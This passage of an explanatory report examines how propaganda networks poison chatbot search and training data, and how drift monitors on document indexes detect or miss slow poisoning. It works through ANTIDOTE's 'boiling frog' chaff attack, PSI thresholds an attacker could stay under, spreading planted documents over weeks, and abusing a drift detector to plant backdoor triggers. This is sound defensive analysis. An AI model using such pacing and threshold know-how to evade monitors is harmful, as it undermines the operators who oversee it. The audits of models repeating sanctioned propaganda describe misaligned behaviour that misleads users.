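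A search service could instead group sites that have the same owner, template or stream of articles, and count each group once. VIGINUM used such shared features to identify the network. Even grouping wouldn't be enough for Volnoye, where two separate Russian state outlets, TASS and Sputnik, reported the same ministry statement. The service would have to trace each report to its original source, as Claude did when it told the user that every report it had found came from one side. Tracing seems more useful than a list for questions in a data void, because it works on sites that nobody has identified and lets readers judge the source.

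Publishing reliable coverage where little exists also helps. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with news organisations to cover such topics in advance, and warn both users and the chatbots that rely on search when a query has few reliable results. But reporters can't anticipate every invented story, so there will always be some questions that have only a false answer online for the first few days.

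### Other campaigns and the companies' replies

In 2026, the British think tank Demos tested how AI models handle claims from a different source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021. It poses as a human-rights organisation and is under EU and US sanctions. Demos questioned models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral on 50 of the foundation's narratives in English, French and German. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, 16.6% of the answers used the foundation's material in a way that could spread the propaganda, such as by endorsing it. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing that the information came from a sanctioned source, and 52% rejected the claims.

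InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that this audit covered 3,000 answers, many more than either 2025 audit. Its rate lies between theirs, but it tested a different source with different questions, so it doesn't settle which 2025 audit was more accurate about Pravda.

OpenAI replied that the model Demos had tested was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. It said it has teams working to limit unreliable sources and covert influence operations. Anthropic also said it has a team for identifying foreign influence operations, and Mistral said it was improving its detection. Google and xAI had not commented when the article appeared. Neither article quotes a company on whether it blocks particular domains or how well its measures work.

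Storm-1516, another Russian operation, stages videos and spreads their stories through several layers of sites and accounts. Lawfare describes how such stories eventually reach search results, where chatbots pick them up. The two campaigns sometimes overlap, as when Pravda helped distribute Storm-1516's effigy video.

How a site's pages load their text can matter more than the size of a campaign in determining whether that text reaches training data. DFRLab examined Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that distributes state media under other names. Many of its pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archived copies DFRLab checked were empty. Press releases on the same sites were ordinary HTML, and Llama reproduced one about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary almost word for word. Nobody has shown that Glassbridge's operators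 were targeting language models, and the press release may have entered the training data by accident.

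## Drift monitors and slow poisoning: from network traffic to document indexes

If hundreds of articles from unfamiliar sites reached the bicycle shop's index in one week, a drift monitor could alert someone before customers saw them. But operators have to update the monitor's reference period as the world changes, and an attacker can use those updates to make poisoned data look normal.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, demonstrated this on internet traffic, more than a decade before shops had chatbots.

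### A detector retrained every week

The team tested a detector for denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a victim with traffic, on 2004 data from Abilene, a US network with 12 main nodes. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions captured most of the variation. The detector raised an alarm when a measurement was too far from any combination of those four directions.

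An attacker who plans to flood a route can prepare by sending extra traffic, called chaff, along it, especially when traffic is already high. This increases the variation on that route, so at the next weekly retraining PCA includes large swings there among the normal patterns, and the later flood no longer stands out.

Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. After one week in which chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. Raising the miss rate to 50% in one week took about 18% more traffic.

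The team also tested a slower attack they called "boiling frog". Before each retraining, the detector discarded all the data it had flagged. Even so, an attacker who increased traffic by 5% a week raised the miss rate to 50% in three weeks. At growth rates of 5% or less, the detector discarded only about 5% of the chaff.

The paper contrasts weekly increases of 5% with the 18% needed in a single week, but three of the smaller increases compound to about 16%. The slow attacker therefore saves little traffic overall. His advantage is that each week looks much like the one before.

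The team's own detector, ANTIDOTE, resists this better because it measures variation by the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the readings' distances from their median. PCA relies on the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can inflate. For the readings 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60, the standard deviation is 22 but the median absolute deviation is 1. An attacker has to control half the data to make the median absolute deviation arbitrarily large. ANTIDOTE also calculates its alarm threshold from medians.

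Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports how both detectors held up over several weeks.

| Weekly growth in traffic | Floods missed by PCA | Floods missed by ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 50% after ten weeks | under 20% after ten weeks |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | peaked within a few weeks, then fell |
| 15% | over 70% after three weeks | peaked within a few weeks, then fell |

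ANTIDOTE's miss rate fell under the faster attacks because it flagged more of the chaff as the amount grew and discarded it before retraining. Without an attack, it performed almost as well as PCA.

These multi-week tests used simulated traffic with no long-term trend. The real Abilene traffic changed so much that PCA often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attack. Nelson argues that steady traffic is the easiest case for PCA, so its failure there is strong evidence against it. By the same reasoning, ANTIDOTE's success on steady traffic is weaker evidence that it would work on data that drift. The team had also designed the strongest attack against PCA, and Nelson leaves open what the worst attack on ANTIDOTE would be.

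### What a monitor compares

An operator can monitor the documents that enter an index, their embeddings, their sources and the answers the system produces. For each document, the operator might track topic, length and perplexity. The sources might be web domains or the accounts that uploaded files.

For data in categories, such as topics or domains, a common measure is the population stability index (PSI):

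PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the old share of documents in category *i*, *a*ᵢ is the new share, and Σ sums over all categories. If no share changes, the PSI is zero. Lenders use it to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people whose data they used to build a credit score. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a PSI below 0.1 customarily means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of quality measures for medical data, sets the upper threshold at 0.2.

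The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits single-number measures such as perplexity. At every possible value, it compares the share of old documents that score at or below that value with the share of new ones, then takes the largest gap. If 60% of old documents but only 45% of new ones have a perplexity of 30 or less, the largest gap is at least 15 percentage points.

Embeddings have hundreds of numbers each, so neither method fits them well. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two collections of embeddings through a similarity function *k*, which is high for embeddings that are close together:

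MMD² = average *k*(old, old′) + average *k*(new, new′) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

If the two collections have the same distribution, documents are as similar across the collections as within them, and MMD² is close to zero. The operator doesn't have to define topics in advance. However, if a share π of the new collection is poison and the rest resembles the old documents, MMD² is only π² times what it would be if everything new were poison, so at 1% poison it is one ten-thousandth of that value.

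### The same 250 documents in a corpus and an index

Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents about bicycle locks, the number that was enough to create a backdoor in Souly's experiment. The table compares a training corpus of 260 million documents with a shop's index of 10,000, using two categories, "locks" and "everything else".

| | Training corpus | Shop's index |
|---|---|---|
| Documents before the attack | 260,000,000 | 10,000 |
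| Documents about locks | 260,000 | 100 |
| Share about locks, before | 0.1% | 1% |
| Share about locks, after | 0.100096% | 3.41% |
| Growth of the topic | 0.1% | 3.5-fold |
| PSI | 0.0000000009 | 0.03 |
| Largest possible Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap | 0.0001 points | 2.4 points |

For the index, the calculation is:

PSI = (0.0341 − 0.01) ln(0.0341 / 0.01) + (0.9659 − 0.99) ln(0.9659 / 0.99) ≈ 0.030

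The topic has grown to three and a half times its old size, but the PSI is less than a third of the customary alarm level. The attacker could plant about 560 documents before the PSI reached 0.1. An operator can calculate such a limit before choosing a threshold. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates how many harmless-looking samples an attacker would need before each of three general anomaly detectors accepted the real attack.

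The fixed threshold is part of the problem because, as critics cited in the 2023 review point out, it ignores both the number of documents and the number of categories. With many documents, even a small PSI can be statistically significant. For two independent batches of 10,000 documents in two categories, the standard approximation puts the 5% significance level at about 0.0008, far below 0.03. With 200 categories instead of two, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.04 on average, enough to hide the planted documents. Testing the lock topic separately is therefore better than combining all topics in one score.

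A stricter threshold doesn't help with the training corpus. If each document had an independent 0.1% chance of being about locks, the number of such documents in a corpus of this size would typically vary by about 500. That is twice the number of planted documents, so no statistic based on the topic's size could reliably detect them.

Retrieval attacks can be even smaller. The PoisonedRAG attacks used five passages per question, and five extra documents about locks would give the shop's index a PSI of 0.00002. A monitor that measures drift only across the whole index will miss attacks this small.

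### Topics, sources and fixed test questions

The shop can get a much stronger signal by monitoring new arrivals instead of the whole index. Suppose it takes in 1,000 documents a week, of which about ten normally concern locks. If all 250 planted documents arrive in one week, the lock topic rises from 1% to about 26% of arrivals, and the PSI is about 0.9. If they arrive over ten weeks, 25 at a time, the topic rises to about 3.5% of arrivals, and the PSI is only 0.03. But a direct test of the topic's count would still raise an alarm, because 35 lock documents are very unlikely to arrive by chance in a week when the shop expects ten.

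Monitoring the sources of documents can reveal poisoning that monitoring their topics misses. If the 25 documents come from five domains new to the index, those domains' old share is zero. The PSI formula would then divide by zero, so the operator needs a category for new domains, and should also track how many of them publish on the same topic. This wouldn't catch an attacker who posts on an established forum.

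The shop should also monitor the assistant's answers. It can write, say, 200 questions that matter to customers, including which lock to buy for a high-theft city, and ask the assistant all of them every night. For each question, software records the retrieved passages and the recommended product, and alerts an employee if the recommendation changes or a new source enters the top five passages. The shop should keep the model and its settings the same, since otherwise the wording and sometimes the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the documents.

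Checking the retrieved passages focuses detection on the few that influence an answer. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports tests on Natural Questions in which the system retrieved poisoned passages in 94.1% of the runs on targeted questions, and in 52.9% of them at least three of the five passages were poisoned. The paper's detector searches the embeddings of the retrieved passages for a group that supports one claim in different words, much as GuardRAG does.

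For trained models, AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* similarly advises developers to compare each new model with earlier versions on the same test datasets before releasing it, and to look for drops in specific areas. Overall accuracy can hide a small poisoned class, as in the experiment with truck recordings.

Fixed questions detect only changes in their own answers. Zou's attack changed none of the answers to untargeted questions, so a random list would probably miss it. The shop should choose questions that someone would have a motive to manipulate. It should also keep the list private and replace some of it regularly, because an attacker who knew the questions could target other wordings. A backdoor would still go undetected, since none of the questions would contain its trigger.

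### Gradual drift and abrupt attacks

According to 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners, a gradual change is more likely to be drift, while one that is "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" is more likely to be poisoning. The agencies reason that attackers often want to alter a model's behaviour quickly.

The rule doesn't help with the training corpus, where 250 documents cause no visible change of either kind. In the shop's index, it works if the attacker plants everything in one week and someone is watching the lock topic. If he spreads the documents over ten weeks, an employee who follows the rule will probably blame ordinary drift. The slow attack in ANTIDOTE is the clearest counterexample, because it succeeded by staying close to the previous week's traffic.

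Innocent changes can also be abrupt. The guidance lists a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, and such a switch would change every distance in the feed at once.

The agencies present the rule only as a likelihood, and it may well be right on average, since most gradual changes have nothing to do with attackers. Investigating abrupt changes first is reasonable because they can do damage sooner. But an operator shouldn't dismiss a change just because it is gradual, especially now that attackers can read the rule too.

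The same guidance recommends regular retraining on the latest data to keep up with drift. That is sensible for accuracy, but weekly retraining also made the slow attack on the traffic detector possible. The guidance advises removing anomalies before training as well, but the traffic detector did this every week and still let most of the chaff through.

An attacker can also exploit the choice of statistics a monitor tracks. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) showed in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that commonly used methods can completely miss real changes that follow certain patterns. A monitor that tracks only average document length, for instance, won't react if an attacker adds a mix of very short and very long documents that leaves the average unchanged. Tracking several measures makes such gaps harder to exploit.

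### Real news and other false alarms

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a popular lock and 200 articles about it reach the shop's index in a week. The number of documents about locks jumps, new domains appear, and the assistant's recommendation changes. A monitor would raise an alarm on all three measures, even though every article may be true. Nelson describes the same problem in network traffic, where a learning program can't distinguish harmless drift from an attack.

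Employees can often tell a real recall from planted reviews by checking the sources. A real recall usually has a notice from the manufacturer or a regulator, and established magazines report it. Planted reviews are more likely to cite each other or to describe no event that can be checked. Someone has to check the sources after each alarm, so the number of alarms matters. If the shop tests 200 topics every week and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, random variation will cause about ten false alarms a week. At 0.1%, it will cause about ten a year. The rise from ten to 35 lock documents would still easily trigger an alarm at the stricter threshold. Real news would add alarms at either threshold.

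Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, provide some evidence that an alarm can be poor at distinguishing attacks from clean data. They tested programs that classify traffic from internet-connected devices and learn continuously as data arrive. The attack replaced some correct training labels with wrong ones. They monitored for drift with EDDM, which tracks the spacing between a program's errors.

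With a Hoeffding tree classifier, EDDM raised 13 alarms on the clean stream, 13 when the attacker had changed 40% of the labels and 10 when the attacker had changed them all. With a Leveraging Bagging classifier, it raised 0, 15 and 10. The number of alarms didn't rise steadily with the amount of poison with either classifier, though the second set of results looks useful because EDDM raised no alarms on the clean stream.

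The Hoeffding tree may be a poor test case. A program that assigned every example to the most common class would get the same accuracy (94.2%) and precision (88.8%). These figures didn't change at 40% poisoning, so it isn't surprising that the alarms didn't either. Poisoning rates of 40% and 100% are also far higher than an attacker would need in a document index. The experiment therefore shows that this monitor can raise many alarms without an attack, but provides little evidence about whether it can detect small amounts of poison.

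Attackers can also cause alarms deliberately. Nwokoye and colleagues warn that poisoned data can trigger false drift alarms that make a system reset its model too early. In a shop, someone could publish harmless but unusual articles for weeks until employees stop taking the monitor seriously. It is safer to send each kind of alarm to a person, with the documents that caused it, than to reset anything automatically.

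### Choosing a clean reference period

A monitor can't detect poison that was already in its reference period. ANTIDOTE assumes that the first week of traffic was clean, but a shop that installs a monitor on a three-year-old index has no week it can safely assume was clean. It could have employees check a sample of the documents on the topics that matter most, or use a version of the index from before any suspicious domain appeared. Neither guarantees a clean reference, but both are better than assuming that last month was clean.

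How often the operator updates the reference also matters. Suppose the attacker adds his 25 lock documents every week. A monitor that compares each week's arrivals with the previous week's detects a jump from 1% to 3.5% in the first week. In the second week it compares 3.5% with 3.5% and finds no change, so it raises no further alarm, even if nobody acted on the first.

A fixed reference avoids this, because the monitor keeps comparing new articles with the original 1%. But the reference gets less useful with age. After two years, electric bicycles might make up twice their former share of the articles, and the monitor would raise the same false alarm every week.

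A compromise is to use the median of the last 12 weeks, for the same reason that ANTIDOTE uses medians. With 25 planted documents a week, the median stays at 1% for the first six weeks of the attack and then moves towards 3.5%, so the shop gets several alarms instead of one. A patient attacker can still outlast the 12 weeks, so the shop can also keep a fixed reference that it checks less often, perhaps once a quarter, and changes only after a person has reviewed the differences.

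### Holding back new documents

Monitoring is more useful if the shop can examine documents before customers see answers based on them. For example, it could quarantine new documents for two weeks in a private copy of the index. Every night, it would run the fixed questions on both the private and public indexes. If the answers stay the same and no topic or source stands out, the new documents go into the public index. If the recommended lock changes, an employee reads the passages responsible.

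Slow poisoning doesn't help the lock maker much against this check. A planted passage is useful to him only if it affects the assistant's answer, and if it affects the answer to one of the fixed questions, the change appears in the private copy whether he plants five passages or 250. He can still target questions that aren't on the list.

Training data are harder to check in batches. In Souly's experiment, 100 poisoned documents didn't produce the backdoor but 250 did. If an attacker spreads 250 documents evenly over ten batches, a developer who tests each batch separately would see only 25 in each test, and all ten batches could pass. The developer also has to test the accumulated data, which takes more computation and still requires some idea of what behaviour to look for.

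With this delay, the shop would keep recommending a dangerous lock for two weeks after its recall unless it made an exception. It could admit recall notices from regulators and manufacturers once it has verified their origin, and delay the rest. It could also quarantine documents from new domains for longer than those from sources with a good record. An attacker who takes over a trusted source would get past this rule, so the shop should also keep running the fixed questions on the public index. If a problem appears in the answers later, the shop can restore an earlier version.

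Releasing documents from quarantine also requires care. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines systems that use a drift detector to find unusual software files. Analysts inspect and label the most unusual files, and developers add them to the training data to keep the malware classifier up to date. An attacker can upload harmless programs that contain a hidden trigger and look unusual enough for the detector to select them. The analysts correctly label these programs harmless, and the retrained classifier may then learn to treat malware with the same trigger as harmless.

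In this arrangement, the drift detector helps the attacker get poison into the training data. Yang and colleagues also found that an attack that evades the classifier doesn't necessarily evade the detector, so the attacker has to evade both. An organization that fine-tunes its assistant on documents a monitor has flagged as new would have a similar weakness, because confirming that a document is harmless to read doesn't establish that it is safe for training.

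### Few tests on document indexes

Published tests of drift monitors on document indexes are scarce, and tests that poison an index slowly over weeks are even harder to find. Most recent evidence comes from related problems, such as network traffic and malware, or from detectors that examine one question at a time. The calculations above show how small a signal a monitor would have to detect, but not how often it would succeed on a real index with real news.

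The closest recent work concerns AI agents that store notes about earlier tasks and retrieve them later. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to detect when these memories gradually change an agent's behaviour, including when the cause is slow-acting poison. It argues that flagging suspicious text isn't enough, and tries to measure how much each retrieved memory contributes to the change. The direct way is to leave out one memory, run the task again and compare the results. Five retrieved memories require five extra runs, which is slow if a customer is waiting. A shop could run the same test overnight on its fixed questions, removing one passage at a time whenever a recommendation changed.

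A detector can also work without a reference period. *When Context Bites* (2026) describes D-Scan, a method that looks for signs of poisoning inside the model while it writes an answer. A mechanism called attention sets how much weight the model gives each part of the prompt, and the paper reports that poisoned passages draw an abnormal amount of it. D-Scan is meant to detect this even when the attack fails to change the answer. It doesn't compare one week with another, so an attacker couldn't shift a baseline by changing the index slowly. Like TRACE, though, it needs access to the model's internal calculations, which rules out most closed commercial models.
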